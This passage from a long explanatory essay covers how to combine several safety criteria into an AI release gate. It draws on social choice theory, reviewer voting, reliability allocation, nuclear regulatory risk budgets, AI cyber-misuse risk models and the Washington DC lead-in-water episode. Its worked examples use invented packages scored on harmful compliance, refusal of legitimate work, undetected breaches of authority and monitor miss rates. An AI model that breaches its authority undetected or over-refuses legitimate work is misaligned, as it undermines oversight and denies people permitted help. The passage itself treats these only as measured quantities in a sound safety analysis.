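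The philosopher Susan Hurley made a different objection, originally about moral values. A person could have had other preferences, but a criterion can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a rule does not need to handle every combination of rankings. The objection is persuasive once the test results are in, but a developer should choose its rule before testing, when it does not yet know how each criterion will rank the packages. Arrow defended unrestricted domain on similar grounds, arguing that anyone who must choose a rule before knowing people's preferences needs it.

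Scott and Antonsson's point about external scales is stronger than their point about regular structure. Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings, but an engineer or AI developer usually has measurements. Those measurements help only if the developer can compare them across criteria.

### What measurements add to rankings

The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that scoring the criteria numerically does not remove the impossibility if each criterion has its own scale, with an arbitrary unit and an arbitrary zero. Muandet (2022), in *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, proved a similar result for algorithms that learn from several sources of data, such as different hospitals. If there are at least three sources and their error scales are not comparable, the only algorithm that meets three basic conditions minimises the error on one source and ignores the rest.

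When a developer adds up different risk measures, an arbitrary choice of units can change which package looks better. Adding the percentages for harmful compliance and missed misbehaviour gives 17 for package B and 22 for E, so B looks better. If the developer instead reports harmful compliance per thousand requests and keeps missed misbehaviour as a percentage, the totals are 44 for B and 31 for E, so E looks better.

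Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes three kinds of comparison that make a satisfactory rule possible. In terms of release gates, they are:

- **Levels.** If the developer can say whether a 21% miss rate is worse than a 5% refusal rate, it can rank packages by their worst result, as the Chebyshev method does.
- **Units.** If it can say how many points of monitoring make up for a point of harmful compliance, it can use a weighted sum.
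- **Fixed points.** If it can say which results are acceptable on each criterion, it can rank packages by how many limits they break, with one criterion to break ties.

The test results contain none of these comparisons. They are judgements about harm, which the developer has to make and defend.

Multiplication needs less. Suppose each criterion has a true zero but its own arbitrary unit. Changing the units multiplies each result $x_i$ by some positive number $b_i$, and

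$$\prod_i (b_i x_i) = \Big(\prod_i b_i\Big) \prod_i x_i.$$

Every package's score changes by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark proved in 1997 that, when all the values are positive, weighted products are the only continuous rules that have this property and respect the Pareto condition. Bayesian statistics also scores a hypothesis with a product, multiplying its prior probability by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Gaertner recounts that the philosopher Samir Okasha proposed this as a way around Arrow's theorem for scientists choosing between theories.

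Percentages, however, have a natural zero at both ends, at no failures and at no successes. Multiplying the four failure rates in the five-package example puts E first and D last. If the developer multiplies the success rates instead, A comes first with 0.761, ahead of E with 0.755. A product of failure rates also gives the best possible score to a model that refuses everything, because its harmful compliance is zero.

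Products therefore suit successive steps in one event, as with undetected breaches of authority, but they are a poor way to combine separate dangers.

### When majority comparisons work

A developer that has only rankings can still avoid majority cycles if the rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the packages can be ordered along a line on which each criterion has one best point and gets worse in both directions from it. Suppose the packages differ only in how much refusal training they received. Harmful compliance is lowest with the most training, refusal of legitimate work is lowest with the least, and breaches of authority might be lowest somewhere in between. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that an odd number of single-peaked rankings never produces a majority cycle, and that the winner is the package at the median best point.

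Earlier work on how often real tests of AI models have this structure was pessimistic. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treated a benchmark's tasks as voters and the models as candidates. Some benchmarks rank models by how often they beat other models. This violates independence, so adding a weak model can change the order of the leaders.

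Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to benchmarks that rank models by their average score, but these rankings can still be unstable. For instance, adding random labels to a task leaves the order of the models on that task unchanged but shrinks the gaps between their scores. The task then has less influence on the average, and the overall ranking can change.

Zhang and Hardt measured both kinds of instability in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the model rankings varied across a benchmark's tasks, the more its overall ranking changed after irrelevant alterations. A release gate has several criteria because they can produce different rankings, so any overall ranking built from them is likely to be unstable.

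Gordienko and colleagues looked for conditions that rule out cycles. They considered the single-peaked pattern and two others. Under group separability, any set of three or more models contains a group that every metric ranks entirely above or entirely below the rest. Under the third condition, any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models. The single-peaked pattern and group separability each guarantee a coherent majority ranking when the number of metrics is odd.

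They tested these conditions on HELM MMLU, a benchmark with 57 subjects, using four measures of accuracy and two of efficiency. With three metrics at a time, the results depended heavily on how different the metrics were:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Coherent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

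Across all combinations of three to six metrics, the majority ranking was coherent in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The 93.65% figure probably overstates how well majority voting would work for a release gate, because four of the six metrics were versions of accuracy, whereas a developer chooses safety criteria to measure different dangers. Most of the model sets were also small, and larger ones satisfied the conditions less often.

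OpenML, another collection of tests, had much less structure. Only four of its 80 datasets met any of the conditions, although 40 still gave a coherent ranking. On another 21, one model beat every other model even though the full ranking contained a cycle. For the remaining datasets, Gordienko and colleagues suggest finding the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group, then choosing from that group based on the application's priorities.

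A coherent ranking can still be a bad guide to safety. In the original five-package example, majority comparisons on any three of the four criteria produce no cycles. Package E wins if the developer leaves out monitoring or legitimate work. Package A wins if the developer leaves out harmful compliance or authority, even though A has the worst results on both of those criteria.

### Incomplete rankings and vetoes

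The developer could also leave some pairs unranked, as Rodemann and Blocher do with training algorithms. Among the five packages, dominance ranks only one of the ten pairs, placing E above C.

Suppose the developer counts the other nine pairs as ties. D then ties with both C and E, although E ranks above C. Two packages that each tie with a third therefore no longer have to tie with each other. But if one package ranks above a second and the second above a third, the first still ranks above the third. This requirement, which is weaker than full transitivity, is called quasi-transitivity.

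Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that relaxing Arrow's ordering condition in this way gains very little, because the only rules it makes possible are oligarchies. Under an oligarchy, if every criterion in a particular group ranks one package above another, so does the overall ranking. Each criterion in the group also has a veto, meaning that if it ranks one package above another, the second cannot rank above the first overall.

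A group of all four criteria gives the rule that counts unsettled pairs as ties. A smaller group decides more pairs but neglects the criteria outside it. If the group contains only harmful compliance and monitoring, B ranks above D no matter how much legitimate work B refuses.

Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1972 that, with at least three criteria, the oligarchy shrinks to a dictator if an improvement in one of two tied packages on any criterion must break the tie in its favour. An oligarchy of two or more criteria can't meet this condition, because when two of them disagree about a pair, the pair has to stay tied even if one package improves on a third criterion.

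An oligarchy resembles a release gate in which every criterion can block a package, but much smaller differences can trigger a veto. D's monitor is two points better than E's, and that alone stops E from ranking above D. With a fixed limit, a criterion blocks a package only when the result is unacceptable, so a small disadvantage against another package doesn't block it by itself.

### Fixed limits and the choice among packages that pass

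Arrow's theorem does not apply when a developer judges one package against fixed limits, because the developer is not ranking anything. The verdict does not depend on other packages, and it stays the same under any change of scale as long as the developer converts the limits too.

The problem returns when several packages pass and the developer can release only one. Under the ELECTRE TRI settings used earlier, both D and E pass. The developer can choose between two packages by a majority of criteria without risking a cycle, and here E wins by three criteria to one. If three or more packages pass, they can form a cycle, as A, B and C did, and the developer needs one of the escapes.

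Counting broken limits doesn't help choose among the packages that meet every limit, because they all have a count of zero. It also ranks the failing packages crudely, because it treats C's large miss and E's small one the same.

The developer could use finer grades, such as "excellent", "good", "acceptable" and "poor", and rank packages by their median grade. This meets versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades, but only if "good" means the same on every criterion. A median also ignores extremes, so a package could rank high despite a terrible result on one danger. The developer could prevent this by applying minimum standards first.

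### When reviewers agree on the risks but not on release

People may also disagree about whether a package meets a limit. Suppose three reviewers must decide whether a package's misuse risk and misalignment risk are each acceptable. They agree that the developer should release the package only if both are.

| | Misuse risk acceptable? | Misalignment risk acceptable? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
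| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even if every reviewer is consistent and agrees that the system should be released when both risks are acceptable, a majority can accept each risk while a majority opposes release. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986 for a three-judge court. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that it extends beyond majority voting. On connected questions, no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual opinions, treat all reviewers alike, apply the same rule to each question using only the reviewers' answers to that question, and always reach complete and consistent conclusions.

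A committee therefore has to treat some questions differently from others. It can decide by premises, which means voting on each risk and letting the release decision follow, and it would then release the package in the table. If it instead decides by conclusions, voting only on release, it does not release the package.

When a gate requires every risk to be acceptable, voting directly on release is never more permissive than voting on each risk separately (the premise-based procedure). If most reviewers favour release, those same reviewers must find every risk acceptable, so each risk would also pass a separate vote. But every risk can pass its own vote even when most reviewers oppose release, and the gap between the two methods can grow with the number of questions. With three reviewers and three risks, all three reviewers could oppose release, each because of a different risk, while every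 risk passes by two votes to one. A developer could exploit the premise-based procedure by splitting one broad question into several narrow ones.

Suppose each reviewer judges each risk correctly 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent. The error rates are then:

| Procedure | Package with two acceptable risks, wrongly blocked | Package with one unacceptable risk, wrongly released |
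|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each risk | 20% | 9% |
| Majority vote on release | 30% | 7% |
| All three must accept both risks | 74% | 0.4% |

Requiring unanimity removes the paradox, because everyone accepts both risks exactly when everyone favours release. But it blocks about three-quarters of good packages, which is hard to justify unless the harm would be catastrophic. The figures also depend on the reviewers making errors independently. If all three rely on the same report from the developer, the committee may be little more reliable than one reviewer.

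When reviewers vote on each risk, the developer learns what to fix. A vote on release alone can block a package without identifying any risk that most reviewers find unacceptable. But voting on each risk gives reviewers a reason to misstate their opinions. Reviewer 2 objects only to the misuse risk, but could block the package by also calling the misalignment risk unacceptable.

A safety committee should settle the procedure before anyone votes, because otherwise whoever runs the meeting can choose the method that gives the result they want. It should fix the list of questions, how the answers determine the decision, and how many objections are enough to block release. It could require unanimity for a catastrophic danger and a majority for the share of legitimate work refused. If it votes directly on release, it should still record each reviewer's answer on every risk, so that the developer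 knows which objections to address.

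## Dividing a total risk budget among several dangers

Severe dangers are easier to compare when they are measured in the same unit. A developer could estimate the yearly chance that its model causes a catastrophe from each danger, set a ceiling on the total, and divide this risk budget among the dangers. The all-limits rule by itself does not limit the total.

### Deriving targets for the parts

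Engineers call this reliability allocation. They start from a target for a whole system and work out how reliable each part has to be. *MIL-HDBK-338B*, a US military handbook on reliability, gives the example of a truck that should run an average of 1,000 hours between failures. The designer of the transmission can't work out from that figure alone how reliable the transmission must be.

Allocation also makes a target easier to test. Bari, Cho and Papazoglou pointed out in *Reliability Allocation in Nuclear Power Plants* that a typical target for reactor core damage allows it so rarely that nobody can verify the target within the plant's life. Component targets are less extreme, so engineers have a better chance of checking them.

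Suppose a system works only if all $n$ of its parts work, and the parts fail independently. If part $i$ works with probability $R_i$ and the system's target is $R^*$, then

$$R_1 \times R_2 \times \dots \times R_n \ge R^*.$$

Many combinations satisfy this inequality, and allocation methods are different ways to choose one. In a release gate, each "part" is a danger, and it "works" if it causes no catastrophe that year. The developer can add up the yearly risks, because the chance of at least one catastrophe is never more than their sum, even if the dangers are related.

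**Equal allocation** gives every part the same reliability target, $R_i = (R^*)^{1/n}$. In the handbook's example, a radio system with a transmitter, a receiver and a coder needs a reliability of 0.729, so each part needs 0.9. A risk budget of 0.001 a year split equally among three dangers allows each about 0.00033. The handbook's main criticism is that this method doesn't account for how hard each target is to reach.

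**The ARINC method**, named after the company Aeronautical Radio, Incorporated, divides the allowance in proportion to past or predicted failure rates. If part $i$ currently has failure rate $\lambda_i$ and the system may have a total rate of $\lambda^*$, the part's new target is

$$\lambda_i^* = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_k \lambda_k}\,\lambda^*.$$

For example, suppose three parts have rates of 0.003, 0.001 and 0.004 failures per hour, for a total of 0.008. If the system is allowed only 0.005, each part must cut its rate by 37.5%, to 0.001875, 0.000625 and 0.0025. In an AI company, this method would give a team a reason to exaggerate the current risk from the danger it manages, since a higher starting figure would get it a larger allowance.

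**The AGREE method** takes its name from the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment, which developed it for the US Army in 1957. It also considers how complex and how important each part is:

$$\lambda_i^* = \frac{-\,n_i \ln R^*}{N\,E_i\,t_i}.$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of components in part $i$, $N$ is the number in the whole system, and $t_i$ is how long the part runs. The importance factor $E_i$ is the probability that the system fails if the part does. A part is allowed a higher failure rate if it has many components, runs only briefly or has a low importance factor.

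Varuvel and Pruno (2018), in *Reliability allocation technique for complex system of systems*, object that AGREE misses the system's target whenever an importance factor is below one. An example in *Program Support for Reliability Allocation from a Standpoint of Technical Requirements* (Catic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2014) seems to confirm this. The system has a target reliability of 0.95 and four subsystems, with 70, 25, 40 and 25 components and importance factors of 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 and 1. Under the paper's version of the AGREE formula for reliabilities, the values allocated to the subsystems multiply to only 0.946.

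But multiplying them assumes that every subsystem failure brings down the system. If a failure of the first subsystem does so only 90% of the time, as its factor implies, the system reaches exactly 0.95. The same reasoning applies to a filter on an AI model. Its failure leads to a catastrophe only if the user wants to do serious harm and has the means, so the filter's allowed failure rate can be far higher than the catastrophe budget. The developer needs evidence for the filter's importance factor, though, because a guess that is ten times too low would allow the filter to fail ten times too often.

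*Assessment of Reliability Allocation Methods for Electronic Systems* (2025) criticises traditional methods for assuming that parts fail independently and at constant rates. The second assumption fits software badly. According to *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, engineers cannot allocate reliability to software as they do to hardware, because the passage of time doesn't directly cause software to fail. An AI model, like other software, fails when it is given particular inputs, so its yearly risk depends on who uses it and what they try.

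### The cheapest way to divide the budget

None of these formulas includes the cost of reducing each danger. Suppose that halving a danger always costs the same amount, however often the developer has halved it already. Reducing danger $i$ from $r_i^0$ to $r_i$ then costs $c_i \ln(r_i^0 / r_i)$, where $c_i$ is larger for dangers that are expensive to control. With a total budget $B$, the developer wants to solve

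$$\min \sum_i c_i \ln \frac{r_i^0}{r_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i r_i = B.$$

At a risk level of $r_i$, removing a little more of danger $i$ costs $c_i / r_i$ per unit of risk. In the cheapest split, this price must be the same for every danger. Otherwise the developer could save money by reducing a danger with a low price a bit further and relaxing one with a high price. Each $r_i$ is therefore proportional to $c_i$, and

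$$r_i = B\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_k c_k}.$$

If the budget is 0.001 a year and the three dangers have cost coefficients of 1, 3 and 6, their shares are 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.0006. If all three start at 0.01, splitting the budget equally instead would cost about 6% more. Unlike in the ARINC method, the starting risks do not affect the shares unless a danger is already below its share. The developer can then leave that danger alone and divide the rest of the budget among the others.

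When some catastrophes are worse than others, $r_i$ should be the expected harm, such as expected deaths per year, instead of a probability. The formula stays the same.

The split that takes the least effort allots the most risk to the danger that is hardest to control. This may be unfair if the dangers affect different people, because one group can bear most of the risk even when the total stays within budget. A developer can prevent this by also capping the risk from each danger, which takes some extra effort.

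### When mitigations undo each other

The calculation so far assumes that money spent on one danger leaves the others unchanged. The following example adds side effects, using invented numbers. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real model.

Let $x_j$ be the effort the developer puts into mitigation $j$, and let $M_{ij}$ be the amount by which one unit of that effort lowers the logarithm of danger $i$. A negative entry means that the mitigation makes the danger worse. Then

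$$r_i = r_i^0\, e^{-(Mx)_i}.$$

A little more of mitigation $j$ reduces the total risk at the rate $\sum_i M_{ij} r_i$, which already subtracts the side effects. If a unit of effort costs $c_j$ and the developer uses every mitigation, the cheapest mix satisfies

$$c_j = \mu \sum_i M_{ij}\, r_i \quad \text{for every } j,$$

where $\mu$ is the price of removing one more unit of total risk. In other words, each mitigation's marginal cost has to match its net effect on all the dangers together.

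Take two dangers and two mitigations with equal costs and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.2 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Mitigation 1 targets danger 1 but makes danger 2 worse, by half as much on the logarithmic scale. Mitigation 2 targets danger 2 and has a milder side effect on danger 1. The condition for the cheapest mix becomes

$$r_1 - 0.5\,r_2 = r_2 - 0.2\,r_1,$$

so $1.2\,r_1 = 1.5\,r_2$ and the budget splits 5 to 4. Without side effects it would split equally. Danger 1 gets more because the mitigation for it does more damage elsewhere.

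Side effects also require the developer to use more mitigation. To lower both logarithms by one unit, the developer needs 1.33 units of mitigation 1 and 1.67 of mitigation 2, for a total of 3 units. This is 50% more than the 2 units needed without side effects.

Two teams working in turn would reach the same numbers. The first team applies one unit of mitigation 1, which makes danger 2 worse by 0.5, so the second team needs 1.5 units of mitigation 2 instead of one. Those 1.5 units make danger 1 worse by 0.3, so the first team adds 0.3 units. Each later round is a tenth the size of the one before, because the two side effects multiply to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

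If they multiply to 1 or more, the rounds never shrink. Call the side effects $a$ and $b$. Both dangers fall only if

$$x_1 > a\,x_2 \quad \text{and} \quad x_2 > b\,x_1.$$

Substituting the second condition into the first gives $x_1 > ab\,x_1$, which is impossible when $ab \ge 1$. The effort required becomes prohibitive well before $ab$ reaches 1. When both side effects are 0.9, reducing the two dangers equally takes ten times as much effort as it would without side effects.

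Adjusting a single mitigation up and down is the borderline case. In the invented example, going from package A to package B divides harmful compliance by 3 and multiplies refused or stopped work by 4.5. On the logarithmic scale, refused or stopped work rises by 1.37 units for each unit that harmful compliance falls. If the developer can reduce refused or stopped work only by undoing the refusal training, harmful compliance rises by 1/1.37 units for each unit that refused or stopped work falls, and the two rates multiply to 1. To improve both criteria, the developer needs a different kind of mitigation, such as verified access.

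Even when no mix of mitigations lowers both dangers, the developer may be able to lower their total. If danger 1 is a hundred times as large as danger 2, halving danger 1 is worthwhile even if danger 2 triples. A total budget would allow this trade even if a separate limit on danger 2 would rule it out.

Real side effects probably change as effort increases, so a developer could trust measured values of $M$ only for small changes to the package it had tested.

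### Barriers that fail together

Developers often use several safeguards against one danger, such as refusal training followed by a filter. If each of these two fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time. But the same unusual wording might get past both, especially if the developer trained them on similar examples.

Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model for such cases. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each barrier's failures comes from a shared cause that defeats all the barriers at once. If each barrier fails with probability $q$, two barriers fail together with probability

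$$\beta q + \left[(1-\beta)\,q\right]^2.$$

With $q$ at 0.01 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the probability of joint failure is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.11%. A modest shared cause therefore makes joint failure about eleven times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent.

Adding a third barrier of the same kind hardly helps. The chance that all three fail is 0.10%, whereas it would be one in a million if they were independent. Halving $\beta$ reduces the two-barrier figure to 0.06%, so the developer would do better to make its existing barriers less alike. Attackers make the problem worse because they search for whatever defeats every barrier, so $\beta$ could be much higher than 0.1 for a determined attacker.

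Uncertainty has a similar effect even when the barriers themselves are independent. Suppose the developer thinks the failure rate of both barriers is either 0.1% or 1.9%, with equal probability, because it tested them with the same doubtful method. The average is still 1%, but the chance that both fail is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.001^2 + 0.019^2) = 0.000181,$$

which is 81% higher than multiplying the two averages suggests. Nuclear engineers have to account for this when they use one uncertain estimate for several components.

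### How nuclear regulators use totals

The nuclear power industry has the longest experience with such budgets. Under the safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Estimating deaths requires a model of what happens after radiation escapes, so plants usually use two substitute measures, the yearly frequency of damage to the reactor core and the frequency of a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can take protective action.

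NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3* (2018) explains how the agency uses these figures when a plant's owner wants to change its design or operation.

| Increase in core damage frequency per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | It considers the change, normally without needing the plant's total |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | It considers the change only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
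| More than 1 in 100,000 | It would not normally consider the change |

The figures for large early releases are ten times lower, and a change has to satisfy both sets. A hundred changes that each add just under one in a million would together use up nearly all of the one in 10,000, so the guide calls for tracking the cumulative effect.

The NRC calls the lines between these regions "intentionally blurry" because the risk estimates are too approximate to settle a case alone. It allows itself some discretion when a request falls near a line, but gives none to owners who approve their own changes. If their estimate exceeds a guideline, they have to treat the guideline as not met, though they can then ask the NRC to review the case. AI developers approve their own releases, so the stricter rule would be the natural one for them to copy.

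Only one of the NRC's five principles concerns total risk. The other four normally require a change to comply with existing regulations, keep several layers of defence, maintain adequate safety margins, and be monitored for its effects. The NRC wants layers of defence partly because they protect against failures that nobody thought to include in the risk estimate. It warns against changes that make barriers more likely to fail together.

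### Trading one nuclear risk for another

A nuclear plant owner can bundle several changes, some of which increase risk while others reduce it. The NRC may accept the bundle on its net effect if it meets certain conditions. The changes should normally be related, for instance by affecting the same system, and the owner has to estimate how each change affects risk as well as the total effect. The bundle should not increase the risk from accident sequences that are already significant, make a minor sequence significant, or create a significant new one.

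The owner also should not accept more risk from fairly likely events, such as a burst steam generator tube, in exchange for less risk from unlikely events, such as earthquakes. Estimates for rare events usually rest on less evidence, so an improvement there is easier to exaggerate.

Replacing package D with package E slightly weakens monitoring but leads to far fewer breaches of authority. Both changes affect the same chain of events, and together they reduce undetected breaches from an estimated 0.36% of tasks to 0.11%. This reduction is a stronger argument for E than its lower rate of refusing legitimate work, which has nothing to do with catching misbehaviour.

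In the mid-1980s, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory studied how to divide risk within a whole reactor. Their full report is *Methodology for allocating reliability and risk*, and a paper by Cho, Papazoglou and colleagues, *A Decision-Theoretic Methodology for Reliability and Risk Allocation in Nuclear Power Plants*, describes the main results. The researchers used a simplified model of a boiling water reactor with 15 accident sequences and 19 variables, such as how often the emergency cooling or a diesel generator would be unavailable.

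They looked for the Pareto set on four objectives: core damage frequency, expected early deaths, expected later deaths, and cost. Rather than starting from a fixed budget, they applied the epsilon-constraint method many times, minimising cost under different limits on the other three objectives.

With core damage held at one in 10,000 per year, spending 60% more reduced expected early deaths from 0.00059 to 0.000083 a year, about a sevenfold drop. Expected later deaths fell only from 0.25 to 0.18. A regulator looking only at early deaths would have thought the extra money very well spent. The researchers laid out the whole set of options so that decision-makers could see what each improvement would cost before they chose a target.

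The cheapest option at each level of core damage shows where a stricter target has its effect:

| Core damage per year | Cost in the model's units | Unavailability of DC power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 44,400 | 0.000055 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 79,500 | 0.000027 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 352,000 | 0.0000056 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 687,000 | 0.0000028 |

The power supply had to become about twenty times as reliable, but seven of the 19 variables kept the same value throughout. An AI developer that cannot agree on a total budget might similarly find that some mitigations should be the same under any plausible budget, and could decide on those first.

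These costs also cast doubt on the assumption behind the 1, 3 and 6 split. In the Brookhaven model, halving the core damage frequency roughly doubled the total cost, instead of adding a fixed amount. If each danger's cost is $c_i / r_i$, the cheapest shares are proportional to the square roots of the coefficients $c_i$. The budget of 0.001 then splits into about 0.00019, 0.00033 and 0.00047, which is much closer to equal. The Brookhaven cost formulas were idealised, so they don't show which assumption suits AI. A developer should try several cost assumptions before relying on any exact split.

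### Estimating the risk from AI

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers work in a similar way, starting with a tolerance for the total risk. One of its examples is a chance of at most 10% a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then translates the tolerance into thresholds for the model's capabilities and for its mitigations, and fixing any two of these three determines the third.

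Suppose a developer allots cyberattacks a 0.0003 probability of catastrophe per year, and estimates that without mitigations its model would cause such a catastrophe with a probability of 0.003 per year. The mitigations then have to prevent at least 90% of that risk. If they can't, the developer has to limit the model's capabilities or not deploy it. The risk without mitigations is very hard to estimate.

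Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, attempted estimates of this kind for nine types of cyberattack. Each model multiplies four factors:

$$\text{yearly damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}.$$

They first used threat intelligence and past cases to estimate each factor for attackers who use little or no AI. They then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two benchmarks of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. To combine the uncertainties, they repeatedly drew random values for all the factors, which produced a range of possible damage.

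In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems available at the time increased the expected damage. The estimates rose significantly further for AI that could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks. AI has advanced quickly since then, so the second estimates may be the better guide to current systems. No single factor explained the increase across all the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. A limit on any one factor, such as the number of attacks, would therefore miss part of the danger.

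The evidence behind the numbers is thin. Nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between, but for only one of the nine types of attack. Language models simulating experts supplied a larger set of estimates, which one human expert checked for implausible values. The models' probability estimates were close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers often showed a much smaller effect from AI. The models' estimates were also less uncertain, especially for more capable AI, where the human estimates varied most.

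A developer that relied on the simulated experts could therefore get a lower total and a narrower range at the capability levels that matter most. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

Multiplying the factors also increases the uncertainty. Suppose each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent and lognormal, the product could be about nine times too high or too low. If all four are wrong in the same direction, it could be 81 times too high or too low.

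A wide range also raises the expected risk. With an error of up to nine times in either direction, the mean of the lognormal distribution is nearly twice its median. The NRC compares means with its guidelines. A developer that compared the median with its budget instead would understate the expected risk by almost half.

### Do invented probabilities mislead?

Critics of such estimates can argue that a made-up probability is worse than none, because people take it more seriously than "we don't know". It can also hide whatever the modellers left out. The NRC calls the uncertainty from such omissions "completeness uncertainty" and says its size is difficult, if not impossible, to determine. Even after decades of nuclear experience, it says risk models cannot yet explicitly assess the influence of an organisation's performance. The gaps are probably larger for AI. Ziosi and colleagues report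 that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways their systems could be misused.

A developer can also adjust uncertain risk estimates until they fit the budget. If the plausible range runs from well below the budget to well above it, a team that wants to release its model can usually find a reason to prefer the lower end.

Defenders of the estimates reply that separate limits imply a total risk whether or not anyone calculates or states it. Campos and colleagues argue that developers already set a risk tolerance implicitly when they choose mitigations, but in a form that most outsiders cannot read. Two people who both call a risk "moderate" may have figures in mind that differ a hundredfold. Murray and colleagues argue that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree.

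The reply shows that a total exists, but not that anyone can estimate it well enough to base a release decision on it. The five invented packages show how much this matters. Suppose the developer guesses that the yearly risk of a catastrophe rises by 1 in 10,000 for each percentage point of harmful compliance, by 2 in 10,000 for each 0.1 points of undetected breaches of authority, and by 0.4 in 10,000 for each point of refused or stopped work. Refused or stopped work adds risk because some victims of attacks go without help.

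| Package | Misuse | Undetected breaches | Refused or stopped work | Total risk per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 17.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 13.6 |
| C | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| D | 4.8 | 7.2 | 2.3 | 14.3 |
| E | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 4.3 |

With a budget of 10 per 10,000 years, only E passes. D fails, even though it is the only package within all four limits. But every package, including A, would be within the budget if the true risks were half the guesses, and none would be if they were two and a half times the guesses. Estimates as uncertain as those for cyberattacks could not support any of these conclusions.

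The comparison between D and E is much more reliable. E is better than D in all three columns, so its total is lower whatever conversion rates the developer chooses. The developer doesn't need to know how many attackers there are, because that number affects both packages in the same way. The NRC similarly expects fewer modelling uncertainties to matter when a plant's owner estimates only a change in risk than when the owner estimates the plant's total risk.

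This comparison depends on which dangers the table includes. It counts the benefit of monitoring only for breaches of authority, so it leaves out D's ability to catch other kinds of misbehaviour that E's monitor might miss. If those matter enough, D could be the safer package. Before relying on the ranking, the developer would have to look for such missing dangers and work out how large they would need to be to reverse it. In this table, they would have to add at least 10 per 10,000 years more to E than to D, more than twice E's entire estimated risk.

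## Building a joint gate from these parts

Water suppliers have long had to meet conflicting safety limits. In Washington, DC, a change that reduced one risk unexpectedly increased another. The case shows why a joint gate needs broad testing and why it matters who sets its limits.

### Paired rules for drinking water

Disinfectants kill microbes in water, but they also react with natural material in it to form by-products that may cause cancer. The EPA's *Interim Enhanced Surface Water Treatment Rule* (1998) explains that the law required the agency to balance the two risks. In December 1998 the EPA issued two rules together, one to limit by-products and one to strengthen protection against microbes, such as the parasite that had made 400,000 people ill in Milwaukee in 1993.

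The EPA saw that a utility might meet the by-product limits by disinfecting less. The microbial rule (eCFR, *Disinfection profiling and benchmarking*) therefore required utilities with fairly high by-product levels to record how well they disinfected. For one main group of by-products, the trigger was a yearly average of 64 parts per billion, 80% of the limit that took effect in 2002.

These utilities had to calculate every day for a year how thoroughly their treatment killed *Giardia*, another parasite. The average for the worst month became the utility's benchmark. A utility was allowed to fall below its benchmark, but before changing its disinfectant it had to consult the state and submit an analysis of how the change would affect disinfection.

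### How lead got into Washington's water

In November 2000 the Washington Aqueduct, which treats the city's water, replaced chlorine with chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia that forms fewer by-products. In *EPA Lead and Copper Monitoring Results*, DC Water, which delivers the water, describes the switch as necessary to comply with the by-product rule. By-products fell by an estimated 47% on average, according to EPA's *Changes in Lead Levels during Annual Switch to Free Chlorine*.

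The switch also released lead from the pipes that connected about 23,000 of the city's 130,000 homes to the water mains. EPA's *Elevated Lead in D.C. Drinking Water* describes the likely chemistry. In the mid-1990s the city used unusually high levels of chlorine to control bacteria. Chlorine is a strong oxidant, and it turned the deposits inside lead pipes into lead dioxide, which barely dissolves. Chloramine is a weaker oxidant, so after the switch the lead dioxide changed into other lead compounds that dissolve more easily, especially when the water's pH is low.

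EPA's *Appendix A IOCCT Designation Letter* (2004) shows that the agency had chosen pH control as the city's protection against corrosion in February 2000, nine months before the switch. But the pH varied and was at times too low to control the new compounds. A treatment meant to control bacteria had accidentally protected people from lead, and a change meant to reduce by-products removed that protection.

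Under federal rules, a utility must act if more than 10% of its samples contain over 15 ppb of lead. Renner (2009), in *Out of Plumb*, reports that lead exceeded 15 ppb in more than 4,000 Washington homes, 300 ppb in hundreds, and 5,000 ppb in a few homes and one school. An inquiry commissioned by Washington's utility found that the utility had left out five samples with high lead levels, which kept it within the limit for a time.

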